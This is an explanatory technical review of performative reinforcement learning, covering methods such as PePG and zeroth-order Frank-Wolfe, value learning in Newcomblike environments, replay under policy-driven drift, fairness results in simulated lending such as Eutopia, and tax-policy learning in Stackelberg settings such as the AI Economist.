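Basu and colleagues tested PePG in an 8 × 8 version of the grid world, where a second agent can override the learner's moves. They ran each method 20 times, for 1,000 rounds per run, with 100 trajectories per round and γ = 0.9. PePG reached a value of about 18, or about 11 with a bonus for randomness. The value for repeated retraining stayed near 0, and mixed delayed retraining (MDRR) didn't improve notably either.

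Retraining was far more stable than PePG. Its successive occupancy measures differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴, while PePG's were still changing by around 10⁻² per round when the experiment stopped. Each round took about 12 seconds of computing for PePG, 13 for retraining and 24 for MDRR.

The reported values are hard to reconcile with the grid the paper describes. The largest single-step penalty it lists is 0.5 for a dangerous cell plus 0.05 for an override, which at γ = 0.9 gives a discounted total of at most 5.5 in either direction. Even a reward of 1 at every step would total only 10, so 18 can't be a discounted return in this grid. The ranking may well hold, since the retraining methods aren't designed to find the optimum, but the size of the gap isn't good evidence of anything.

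The convergence guarantee is also weaker than it looks. For the exponential family, Basu and colleagues prove that the best policy PePG passes through is within

ε + O(1/(1 − γ))

of the optimum. More training shrinks ε but not the other part. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every policy has a value between −10 and 10. Taking the hidden constant as 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 10, which is half the full range. (The proof has an additional factor of √2.) A bank that refuses everyone and earns nothing has a value of 0, and no policy is worth more than 10, so this bank meets the guarantee without learning anything. If rewards are never negative, every policy meets it. Changing γ doesn't help, because the range and the allowed shortfall grow together.

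A more general theorem in the same paper covers any smooth response. The shortfall it allows shrinks as the population becomes less sensitive. With γ = 0.9 and the most favourable data, the theorem guarantees a shortfall below 1 if the sensitivities of rewards and transitions sum to less than about 0.0035. As with retraining, the theory is informative mainly when the population hardly responds.

### A correct gradient can still lead to the wrong place

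The earlier lending example shows why no general theorem guarantees more. If the bank approves a fraction θ of applicants, the average loan earns 2θ − 1.5, which is also the ordinary gradient of profit per applicant. The population's response adds 2θ, so the correct gradient is 4θ − 1.5.

A bank that follows the correct gradient ends up approving everyone if its starting approval rate is above 37.5%, whereas with retraining it would have to start above 75%. If it starts below 37.5%, it still ends up refusing everyone. At an approval rate of 10%, for example, approving slightly more people loses money even after they have responded, and a gradient measures only the effect of small changes.

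Rewarding randomness can help here. The *entropy* of the bank's decision, −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ), is highest at θ = 1/2 and zero when the decision is certain. It rises very steeply as the decision moves away from certainty, so a bank that adds λ times the entropy to its objective always has some reason to stop refusing everyone. With λ = 0.6, the correct gradient leads from any starting point to a 98% approval rate, where the bank earns 0.46 per applicant out of a possible 0.5. With λ = 0.5, a bank that starts with an approval rate below about 20% gets stuck near 10%.

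The regulariser for retraining made this same lending problem worse. It steadied a learner that ignored the population's response, whereas this one helps a learner that accounts for the response escape a bad region.

### Finding the gradient by experiment

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang, builds on this effect with a method that needs no model of the population's response. The bank deploys slightly altered versions of its policy and sees which do better. The method is called *zeroth-order* because it uses only these values, not a formula for the slope. Each round works as follows.

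1. The bank draws N random directions u₁, …, u_N. Each moves a little probability from some actions to others.
2. For each direction it deploys π + δuᵢ and π − δuᵢ, and measures the long-run value of both in the environments they produce.
3. It estimates the gradient as

   g = S(A − 1)/(2Nδ) × Σ [V(π + δuᵢ) − V(π − δuᵢ)] uᵢ

   for S states and A actions.
4. In each state it finds the action with the largest entry in g, and moves a small fraction of the way towards a policy that nearly always takes that action. This is the *Frank-Wolfe* method.

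In the two-action example, a platform at θ = 0.5 could deploy 0.55 and 0.45. It would earn 0.489 and 0.509, so it would estimate the slope as −0.02/0.1 = −0.2. This is the correct value, and the platform would get it without having to work out why viewers respond as they do.

Chen and Huang prove that their method comes as close as desired to the optimum of the entropy-regularised problem, provided that the regulariser outweighs the response. The exact condition is μ ≥ 0, where

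μ = Dλ/(1 − γ) − 6γS(1 + λ ln A)/(D(1 − γ)³) × [ε_p(√A + γε_p√S) + (1 − γ)c_p] − [(1 − γ)c_r + 4ε_r(√A + ε_p√S)]/(D²(1 − γ)²)

D is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, ε_p and ε_r are the sensitivities of transitions and rewards, and c_p and c_r limit how abruptly the slopes of those responses change. Increasing the regulariser λ helps in the first term but hurts in the second, so no λ is large enough if transitions respond strongly enough.

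With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and no curvature, ε_p has to be below about 0.000002, even if every policy visits all ten states equally often. If only the rewards respond, with a sensitivity of 0.01, a solution exists but λ has to be at least about 570. The entropy bonus can then total nearly 4,000, while the rewards add up to at most 10, so the optimal policy for the regularized problem chooses between the two actions almost uniformly at random.

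The number of policies the bank has to try grows as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Chen and Huang's test had only five states and four actions. It ran for 401 rounds with 1,000 pairs of policies in each, and a simulator evaluated all 802,000 policies in under two hours. A bank that deployed one a month would need about 67,000 years. If it could run 1,000 policies at once in cities that didn't influence one another, it would need about 67 years, and people in different cities would get different rules throughout.

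The altered policies in that test also differed from the original by only δ = 0.0001. In the two-action example at θ = 0.5, moving θ by that much in each direction gives two policies whose average rewards differ by 0.00004. If every viewer either likes or dislikes a video, each version needs more than 300 million viewers before this difference exceeds the random noise. A larger δ reduces the noise but makes the estimate less accurate when the value is a curved function of θ. Real people might not notice such a small change, and then the experiment would measure the ordinary gradient and miss their response to the policy.

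In the test, Chen and Huang's method beat retraining, although λ was 0.5, far too small for the theorem to apply. The reward for an action was the probability with which the policy chose it, so the learner got more reward by being predictable. Both methods started from a policy that chose all four actions equally often. Every action had the same reward under that policy, so retraining never changed it.

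But the correct gradient is also zero at that starting policy, by symmetry, even though the policy isn't optimal. Its value is about 18.9 with the entropy bonus, compared with 20 for always taking the same action. The new method probably escaped because Frank-Wolfe steps have a fixed length, so even a tiny error in the estimated gradient moves the policy away from its starting point. An ordinary gradient method with exact gradients would also have stayed there.

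### What value learning converges to

Q-learning and related methods mostly take the action with the highest estimated long-run value, and they don't follow a gradient of the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such learners in environments whose transitions and rewards depend directly on the policy. This was two years before the work on performative reinforcement learning. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about an agent who faces an accurate predictor of its choices.

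Their main theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimated value, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become correct for that policy. Any policy it settles on is then *ratifiable*, meaning that no action would do better than those the policy takes, given that people expect this policy. This is essentially performative stability. In the two-action example, the only ratifiable policy is never to show a, so Q-learning can't settle on the optimal mix either. The lending example has three ratifiable policies: refusing everyone, approving everyone, and approving exactly 75%, the rate at which a loan earns nothing on average.

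Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars, citing reports that human drivers bully cautious ones. Their version of Newcomb's problem fits this case. Suppose a car can hold its lane or give way, and holds its lane with probability p. Other drivers know p and behave better towards a car that they expect to hold its lane. The average rewards are

hold: 10p, give way: 5 + 10p

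Giving way is always better by 5, whatever the other drivers expect. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to hold the lane, which earns 10. A value learner that starts at p = 0.5 finds that holding earns 5 and giving way earns 10, and gives way more often. Other drivers then become more aggressive and both rewards fall, but giving way still looks better by 5. The learner ends up always giving way and earns 5.

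The learner's estimates can be accurate at every stage, but they cover only what a single action would earn given the car's current reputation, not what the car would earn with a different one. More exploration doesn't change this. A car that started out always holding its lane and never tried anything else would keep earning 10. If it experimented occasionally, it would learn that giving way earns more at its current reputation, and so move away from the best policy.

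Value learners sometimes don't settle on a policy. In one of the paper's test problems, based on a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo while Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of the two cities. If q is the probability of choosing Aleppo, choosing Damascus earns 10q on average and choosing Aleppo earns 10 − 5q. Each city becomes a worse choice relative to the other as the traveller becomes more likely to choose it, and the two are equal at q = 2/3. Choosing Aleppo with that probability is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one.

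An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random experiments, so it always strongly favours one city and can't settle there. A softmax learner, whose action probabilities rise gradually with the estimated values, can settle there, and did so reliably in simulations of 5,000 rounds if its randomness faded slowly enough.

Softmax doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy gets pushed away from it. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a learner almost surely never settles. Rock-paper-scissors seems to have a similar effect if the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss scores −10 while a win scores 1. Always playing rock would be one of the best policies, since every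 game is then a draw. But a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper wins, switches to paper, and then finds that scissors beats paper. In simulations, ε-greedy learners went through longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the cycling never ends.

They are not entirely pessimistic, because most of what a car meets on the road depends on its actions and only partly on its reputation. They also mention the alternative of learning the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements one such agent, which considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation. So far the agent handles only problems in which the state doesn't change.

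### When the old data come from a different environment

Q-learning needs a lot of data, so practical versions keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they learn from repeatedly. The policy has usually changed since those transitions happened. This is harmless in a fixed environment, because what happened to an applicant after a loan doesn't depend on why the bank made the loan. *GB-DQN* (2025), a method for drifting environments, therefore doesn't correct for old policies. But its buffer mixes transitions from before and after the environment changed, so it samples recent ones more often.

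Other methods do correct for the change of policy, by *importance weighting*. If a bank collected data under policy μ and wants to learn about policy π, it counts each trajectory in proportion to how much more likely that trajectory would be under π. When the environment also responds to the policy, the correct weight is

∏ π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ) × ∏ P_π(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)/P_μ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The bank can compute the first product, which corrects for the changed policy, because it knows both policies. The second product corrects for the changed environment. Standard methods set it to 1, and computing it takes the same kind of response model that PePG needs. If the rewards have changed, the bank has to replace the recorded rewards as well. (The term also has another use. The importance weights in *GB-DQN* only compensate for sampling some transitions more often than others, and don't correct for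 the environment.)

Suppose the platform in the two-action example has data from θ = 0.5, where action a earned 0.4 and action b earned 0.6. To estimate the reward at θ = 0.25, importance weighting counts each showing of a half as much and each showing of b one and a half times as much. The estimate is 0.55, but the true value is 0.525. For θ = 0, the estimate is 0.6 and the true value is 0.5. A platform that learned only from these data would choose θ = 0 and expect to gain 0.1, but its reward would stay at 0.5.

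How much old data are worth depends on how far the environment has moved. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this in a simple model, in which old observations are off by an amount M and every observation has noise variance σ². With n old observations, the best weight for each of them, relative to a fresh one, works out to

σ²/(σ² + nM²)

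For a repayment rate near 90%, σ² is about 0.09. If the rate has moved by 10 percentage points, 1,000 old loans carry as much information as 9 new ones, and no number of old loans carries more. If the rate has moved by one point, 1,000 old loans carry as much information as about 474 new ones.

Methods for drifting environments generally assume that older data are less accurate. When the policy causes the change, the distance between the old and new policies matters more than the data's age, because M is at most the sensitivity times that distance. If the bank had nearly the same lending rule three years ago as it does now, records from that time may be more useful than last month's records under a very different rule. A buffer that favours recent data would discard those older records.

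*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) introduces DEER, a method that tries to separate changes in estimated value caused by a changed environment from those caused by an improved policy. It uses the changes caused by the environment to decide which transitions to replay. On four simulated robot tasks, DEER performed 11.5% better than the best existing replay methods, and 22.5% better when the environment changed drastically. But if people respond to the policy at once, every improvement in the policy also changes the environment, so DEER would have to separate two causes that always occur together.

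*Offline learning*, in which the bank learns only from existing records, is the most vulnerable to the population's response. If the records come from a single policy μ, choosing the policy that looks best on those records amounts to one round of retraining.

Staying close to μ limits the error in the estimated value. The analysis by Basu and colleagues implies that, with both sensitivities at 0.01, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, changing every decision probability by at most 0.1 makes the estimate wrong by at most 0.1, out of a range of 20. But taking many small steps, each based on fresh records, is the ordinary policy gradient. In the two-action example, a platform at θ = 0.25 would predict that moving to 0.2 raises its reward from 0.525 to 0.53, when in fact it would fall to 0.524.

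Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove a related trade-off for supervised prediction, in which a model can learn less from its data the more it affects them. They apply their bounds to German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, where predictions help determine which job training unemployed people get.

A record of the value each whole policy achieved doesn't go out of date in this way. If people respond fully and nothing else changes, the platform's result at θ = 0.5 is still correct years later, however often the policy has changed in between. With exact results from three different values of θ, the platform in the two-action example could fit a parabola and find the optimum at 1/4. But the number of results needed grows quickly with the number of policy parameters. A bank that sets a separate approval probability for each of 100 credit scores would need results from 5,151 policies to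 fit the equivalent surface, even if profit really were a quadratic function of those probabilities.

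## Which learner and which objective do best in simulated lending?

A simulator can test dozens of lending rules on the same starting population, which a bank can't do with real borrowers. But its designers have to assume how people respond to loans and refusals, and that assumption largely determines which rule performs best.

### Static fairness rules over many steps

Liu and colleagues followed their borrowers for a single step. In 2020 D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended the same lending problem to many steps, using the simulator described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020). One simulated bank maximised profit. Another did so while satisfying equal opportunity at every step, meaning it approved the same share of creditworthy applicants in both groups.

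The second bank sometimes set a lower score threshold for the disadvantaged group. As a result, that group's credit scores fell further, and the gap between the groups grew wider than under plain profit maximisation. But the group also received many more loans, so whether the rule helped depends on whether one measures loans or credit scores.

Equal opportunity at every step also doesn't guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of creditworthy applicants in the first year and 80% in the second, in both groups. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, and the other has 300 and then 100, the bank approves 72.5% of the first group's creditworthy applicants over the two years and 57.5% of the second group's.

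*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) tests proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, in this kind of simulator. An existing version that added ordinary fairness terms to the long-term objective kept approval rates similar, but the gap in credit scores grew over time. The paper's version rewards the learner for narrowing the score gap and flips close decisions when that makes approvals more equal. It had the smallest score gap of the methods compared, at a similar profit.

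They also explain why the score gap is a sensible target. If one group's scores would have to move by 10 points on average to match the other's, and the approval probability changes by at most one percentage point per score point, the approval rates can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, instead compare the groups' expected gains in qualification, and separate the policy's direct and delayed impacts.

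### How Eutopia works

Eutopia, the simulator by Palit and colleagues, adds applicants who respond to the bank. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on American census records. Their wealth ranges from $10,000 to $200,000, and the men are $13,200 richer on average. A typical loan is $30,000 at 18% interest. A borrower who repays gains about $5,100 and one who defaults loses nothing, so nobody's wealth falls.

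Each person's chance of default never changes. Among both men and women, it runs from 5% for the richest to 25% for the poorest, so the two groups are equally risky. The bank breaks even at a default rate of 15.3%, just above the average of 15%. Lending to everyone therefore earns about $90 per loan, while lending only to the safer half earns about $1,900.

How often a group applies depends mainly on its average wealth μ_g relative to the overall average μ̄. The base rate is proportional to

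max(0.5, 2[1 + 2(μ_g/μ̄ − 1)])

If men's wealth is 10% above the average and women's is 10% below it, men are 22% richer but apply for loans 50% more often. With equal approval rates, men also gain 50% more wealth, so the relative gap widens. The base rate for women can fall to a quarter of what it would be if the groups were equally rich.

Each approval also raises the group's application rate for a short time. A refusal has no effect of its own, but the boost fades without new approvals. With the paper's settings, one approval leads to only about 0.1 extra applications, so relative wealth matters far more than this boost. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) models a more personal response, in which people opt out after repeated unjust denials or after seeing how their peers fared.

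Palit and colleagues compare three learners. The first follows the ordinary policy gradient. The second, soft actor-critic, learns the value of decisions from stored experience and gets a bonus for randomness. The third, PePG, follows the gradient that includes the population's response. Each learner trains for 1,000 episodes and then keeps learning through 3,000 episodes of deployment. Each episode has 200 decision rounds, and each setting is run 10 times.

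The bank's objective is profit plus a fairness term. This term is based on either outcomes (each group's average wealth) or opportunity (each group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants). For either measure, the bank can penalise the gap between the groups, reward improvement for the worse-off group (the "max-min" objective), or reward the total. The table gives the final wealth gap in thousands of dollars, then total profit in billions.

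| Objective | Ordinary gradient | Soft actor-critic | PePG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, gap penalty | 745; 0.4 | 8; 5.3 | 72; 1.3 |
| Outcome, max-min | 3,190; 1.1 | 1,074; 5.4 | 3,082; 1.3 |
| Outcome, total | 3,170; 1.1 | 1,517; 6.9 | 1,956; 4.7 |
| Opportunity, gap penalty | 3,155; 1.1 | 1,511; 7.0 | 1,087; 7.4 |
| Opportunity, max-min | 3,177; 1.1 | 1,509; 7.0 | 208; 6.7 |
| Opportunity, total | 3,116; 1.1 | 1,516; 7.0 | 535; 6.8 |

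In five of the six cases, the ordinary policy gradient ends up approving at least 95% of applicants, and men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as women's, as it does under a fixed rule that approves everyone. In the sixth case, which adds a penalty on the wealth gap, the learner approves about 30% of applicants, and women's wealth grows five times as fast as men's.

PePG with a penalty on the wealth gap gives the paper's best result. The final gap is $46,500, compared with $745,000 for the ordinary gradient, and the bank earns $4.9 billion, about two thirds of the $7.5 billion it earns when PePG's only objective is profit. The final gap is larger than the initial one, but by then the average person has gained more than $700,000.

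This result isn't in the table because Palit and colleagues set the penalty by hand. The usual method raises the penalty while the gap exceeds 12% of average wealth and lowers it otherwise. When PePG uses that method, the penalty keeps moving between its maximum and nearly zero, and profit drops to $1.3 billion. The hand-set version holds the penalty at 1.87, so an average repaid loan earns the bank a bonus of $1,870 if the borrower belongs to the poorer group and costs it $1,870 otherwise. Palit and colleagues ran only PePG with a fixed penalty, so the drop in the gap from $745,000 to $46,500 reflects a change of both penalty and learner. With the same adjustable penalty as the other learners, PePG's gap is $72,000 and its profit is about 17% of the maximum.

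### Why equal approval rates don't keep wealth equal

When PePG is penalised for unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, the penalty falls to its minimum within the first 40 of 3,000 episodes. From then on, the bank in effect maximises profit. The final wealth gap is $1.09 million, not much smaller than the $1.18 million that PePG reaches without a fairness term.

The bank approves 65% of applications from each group. But men file 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so the average man gets 318 loans and the average woman 80. The share of women who get a loan in each episode is at least 5% early on but later falls to 1.8%, while the share of men rises to 12%.

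Women apply less because men have become relatively richer, not because the bank refuses women more often, and every further round of equal approvals adds to men's lead. The constraint compares only people who apply, so the bank keeps meeting it while women disappear from the applicant pool. The bank also never lends to 24% of the men and 21% of the women.

A limit on the wealth gap stays relevant because the gap keeps reopening. The adjustable penalty is at its maximum in about half of all episodes. Everybody gets a loan at some point with the adjustable penalty, and all but 1% of each group do with the hand-set penalty.

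However, measuring outcomes is not enough by itself to close the wealth gap. Under the max-min outcome objective, men end up $3.19 million ahead with the ordinary gradient, while women end up $3.08 million ahead with PePG. The ratio of men's wealth growth to women's is 10.2 with the ordinary gradient and 0.10 with PePG. PePG begins deployment with a large weight on women, the poorer group at that point, and over the first 100 episodes it approves them at a rate 69 percentage points higher than men. As a result, women overtake men in wealth. By about episode 1,000 the bank approves everyone, but the richer group applies more, so women's lead keeps growing. Women end up with 790 loans each, compared with 80 for men.

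Palit and colleagues treat this as an improvement by PePG because 0.10 is closer to 1 than 10.2 is. But both values differ from 1 by about a factor of ten, so the inequality is proportionally as large as before.

### Does the response-aware learner really win?

According to the paper, PePG beats the ordinary gradient on profit, wealth gap and inequality ratio under all six objectives. The averages support this by the paper's own measures, but individual runs vary widely. Under the max-min opportunity objective, for example, PePG's wealth gap is $208,000 with a standard deviation of $1.33 million.

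The published gaps also understate how unequal a typical run is. Palit and colleagues average each group's wealth over the ten runs before taking the difference, so runs that favor men offset runs that favor women. For the adjustable penalty on the wealth gap, this method gives a gap of $72,000, but the average gap within a run is $252,000. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed across runs, the $208,000 figure corresponds to a typical gap of about $1 million, and the headline figure of $46,500 to about $75,000. The headline result is therefore still reasonably well supported, unlike the apparent runner-up.

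The ordinary policy gradient is also a weak baseline. Most of the profit in Eutopia comes from telling safe borrowers from risky ones, which a bank would need to do even if nobody responded to its policy. A simple rule that uses everyone's default risk and ignores the population's response earns $9.0 billion, while the ordinary gradient earns about $1.1 billion even when trained only for profit. One likely reason is that the gradient attributes a round's result equally to every applicant in it, typically a dozen or more people, which makes it hard to learn which approvals were good.

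Soft actor-critic also has no model of the population's response, but it does much better. In the table, it has a smaller wealth gap and a higher profit than PePG under all three outcome objectives. With the penalty on the wealth gap, it ends with a gap of $8,000 and a profit of $5.3 billion, both better than even the hand-set version of PePG. The $8,000 is averaged in the same way as the other gaps, so gaps in individual runs may have cancelled out here too.

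Palit and colleagues leave soft actor-critic out of their main comparison because it learns nearly the same risk cutoff whatever the fairness objective. They attribute the small gap to applying this cutoff equally to both groups. But soft actor-critic had almost the same approval rates under four other objectives, where the gap was about $1.5 million. The penalty must therefore have had some effect, perhaps by correcting small differences before they could grow.

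Its success makes sense given what the learners can observe. In their experiments, Palit and colleagues let every learner see both groups' average wealth and current application rates, although they argue that the bank can't treat the population as the state because application rates are hidden. Apart from the hidden default risks, wealth and application rates largely determine who applies next, so the problem is close to an ordinary MDP with the population as its state.

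PePG has a large advantage of its own because in each episode it simulates the future from the current population, using Eutopia's actual equations for wealth and applications, and calculates how each decision changes later rewards. A real bank would have to estimate those equations. PePG also trains on a population whose history carries over between episodes, as in deployment, while the ordinary gradient trains on one that resets each episode. An experiment could isolate the value of anticipating people's response by giving both learners the same simulated futures but holding applications and wealth fixed for one of them.

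Even with the right equations, PePG has trouble when people respond strongly. With the adjustable penalty on the wealth gap, the average gap within a run was $96,000 when the response was half as strong and $1.2 million when it was twice as strong. At the stronger response, only some runs kept the gap under control. Starting with a smaller gap didn't reliably help. When Palit and colleagues halved the initial gap, the average final gap rose from $252,000 to $497,000, though the spread between runs was even larger than that.

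### When fairness also pays the lender

In Eutopia, the bank gives up about a third of its maximum profit to keep the wealth gap small. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a fairer policy can also be better for the bank. They compare a range of fixed policies after borrowers have responded once, and they don't train a learner.

Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If this applicant repays, their score rises, and their chance of repaying the next loan might be 90%. That loan would earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth 0.83 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 in future profit, so the bank should lend to people slightly below its usual cutoff.

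A fairness rule can push the bank in that direction. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on American credit scores, with a rule that aims to lower the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A default cost 150 points and a rejection 50. They then varied the gain from repayment:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are too low | Cutoff for Black applicants at the lowest sensible weight |
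|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

The weight runs from 0 for pure profit to 1 for pure fairness. The profit-maximising cutoff for Black applicants is about 655. The cutoff for white applicants stays fixed throughout. A weight is too low if a higher one would improve either the bank's later results or fairness without worsening the other.

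Penalising the gap in rejection rates works less well. The bank can shrink that gap by refusing more white applicants, and the cutoff for white applicants rises from about 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approaches 0.4. Because they make up 88% of the population, the bank loses more from refusing them than it gains from lending to more Black applicants. The bank's later results are best when the fairness weight is zero.

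The max-min rule does better than the gap penalty in this study, while in Eutopia the gap penalty on wealth does better than max-min. These results are compatible. Valdrighi and colleagues measure rejections after one round of responses, and a bank can always equalise rejections by refusing more people. Palit and colleagues measure wealth over 600,000 rounds, in which a group that gets ahead applies more and pulls further ahead, and a max-min objective doesn't directly penalise that lead.

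### What each model assumes about a loan

In the simulations of Yin and colleagues, approving everyone is close to the worst long-run policy, because it gives people little reason to become qualified. In Eutopia, loans make people richer and defaults cost them nothing, so every applicant benefits from approval. Approving everyone there creates the most wealth per application, but that wealth is distributed very unequally.

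In the model of Liu and colleagues, a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repayment helps, so a loan helps people on average only if their chance of repayment is above two thirds. Everyone in Eutopia repays at least 75% of the time, so a loan would help them all on average under the same assumption. Palit and colleagues say that Eutopia reproduces the delayed harm that D'Amour and colleagues found under equal opportunity. But the causes differ, because the disadvantaged group takes on too many loans that it can't repay in the earlier simulation and gets too few loans in Eutopia.

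A bank that used Eutopia's recommended objective in the population that Yin and colleagues assume could widen the wealth gap. The objective credits the bank with the wealth that each loan to the poorer group should create. It uses this estimate rather than the measured gap because one round of approvals changes average wealth by only about one part in 100,000. But Yin and colleagues assume that easier acceptance makes people less likely to qualify, in which case extra lending to the poorer group would widen the gap. An adjustable penalty would then rise and increase the reward for lending to that group. A learner rewarded for reducing the measured gap could learn to be stricter, but one that earns a bonus for every loan to the poorer group would have little reason to.

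## What if people or firms plan around the policy?

Many of the simulated populations described so far change by a fixed rule. In the replicator model, for example, people copy whoever in their group did well last month, regardless of the bank's plans for next year. But a taxpayer with an accountant, or a firm with a pricing department, can study the policy and choose a *best response*, the behaviour that benefits them most under it.

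Best responders can change course on the day a new rule appears, before it has produced any data. They can also react to parts of the rule that are never used, such as a fine so high that nobody risks it. A small change in the rule can also cause a large change in their behaviour. A taxpayer who gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 900 if audited will cheat when the chance of an audit is 9.9%, but not when it is 10.1%.

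### Leaders and followers

In a *Stackelberg game*, one side (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other side (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader's problem is

maximise V_L(π, b(π)) over π, where b(π) maximises V_F(π, b) over b

V_L and V_F are the values to the leader and the follower. This is a *two-level* optimisation because evaluating each of the leader's policies requires first solving the follower's problem. In performative MDP terms, the follower's best response produces the environment, and the leader wants the performatively optimal policy.

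Suppose a worker chooses how much to work, h, and pays a tax rate τ on earnings. Work has a cost in effort of h²/2, so the worker maximises

(1 − τ)h − h²/2

and chooses h = 1 − τ. The tax authority wants revenue, τh. If it commits to a rate and takes the response into account, it maximises τ(1 − τ). The best rate is 50%, which raises 0.25 and leaves the worker with a net gain of 0.125.

Suppose the tax authority and the worker learn at the same time, each treating the other's current behaviour as fixed. As long as the worker does any work, a higher tax rate seems to bring in more revenue, so the authority keeps raising it and the worker keeps working less. Eventually the rate reaches 100% and the worker does no work, so both get nothing.

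Waiting for the worker to adjust before every update doesn't fix this. If the authority still treats h as fixed when it computes the update, it reaches the same rate, only more slowly. The authority has to compare the revenue from different rates after the worker has adjusted to each. The gradient it follows should therefore be h + τ × dh/dτ = 1 − 2τ instead of h.

The authority also has to keep to the rate it promised. Once the worker has done 0.5 units of work at a promised rate of 50%, the authority could double its revenue by raising the rate to 100%. A worker who expects that won't work at all. So an authority that is free to reoptimise after people have acted can do worse than one that isn't, even if it predicts their behaviour perfectly.

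### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the economic models of his time, which used estimates of people's past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that a new policy changes people's expectations and which decisions are best for them, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

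Suppose the authority has charged 30% for many years, and the worker has always done 0.7 units of work. A model fitted to these records predicts that a rate of 60% will raise 0.42. It actually raises 0.24, because the worker cuts back to 0.4 units.

Economists responded by modelling what they expect to stay the same, such as preferences and technology, and deriving behaviour from that. If the authority knows that the cost of effort is proportional to h², it can predict revenue at every rate from one observation. But it can't confirm that assumption from the records. With the right constant, a cost proportional to h³ fits them equally well, and it implies revenue of 0.32 at a rate of 60% and a best rate of 67% instead of 50%.

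The critique applies directly to a learner that trains in a model fitted to past data. The model may be reliable for policies like those in the records, but the learner will search for policies that look better. These may be quite different, and even a model that fits the past closely may predict their effects poorly.

In Mi and colleagues' model, simulated households imitate recorded household behaviour, and economic theory supplies the structure of the rest of the economy. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps with the real one by 94.9%, and forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 are within 0.8% of the actual levels. But the model is worse at predicting changes in individual behaviour, especially in hours worked, which matter most for taxes. An AI agent that tested tax policies in the model before choosing one achieved 10.29% higher GDP during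 a simulated epidemic than an agent that chose without testing. Because this GDP is also simulated, the result depends on the simulated households responding to new taxes as real ones would.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), simulated taxpayers instead learn their own responses. The paper's main economy is a small grid where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year a planner, also a reinforcement learner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The agents share the revenue equally.

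Two-level learning is unstable because each side's environment changes whenever the other side learns. Zheng and colleagues stabilised it in stages:

1. The agents first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of effort rose gradually to its full level. With the full cost from the start, unskilled agents tend to learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes then began with a cap of 10% on every rate, which rose gradually over time.
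3. At first, the planner chose rates almost at random, so that the agents learned to respond to many different tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.
4. Both sides received a bonus for randomness, which kept them from settling too early.

The third step achieves much of what commitment would. The agents see the year's rates before they act and have learned what to do under each, so the planner's reward already reflects their response. The second phase lasted a billion steps, or ten million simulated tax years.

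The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best marginal tax rate at income z in a simpler economy:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

G(z) is the average weight the planner gives to people who earn more than z, a(z) compares the number of people near z with the number above it, and the *elasticity* e(z) measures how strongly income reacts to the tax rate. In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same schedule and achieved the same welfare. In the grid economy, it did better than the formula:

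| Measure of welfare | Gain with 4 agents | Gain with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, weighted towards the poor | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

This test was fair in one respect, because Zheng and colleagues gave the formula whichever elasticity worked best. That value was about 3, while a standard regression on the simulated tax records gave 0.87. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, for example, the formula gives a tax rate of 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3.

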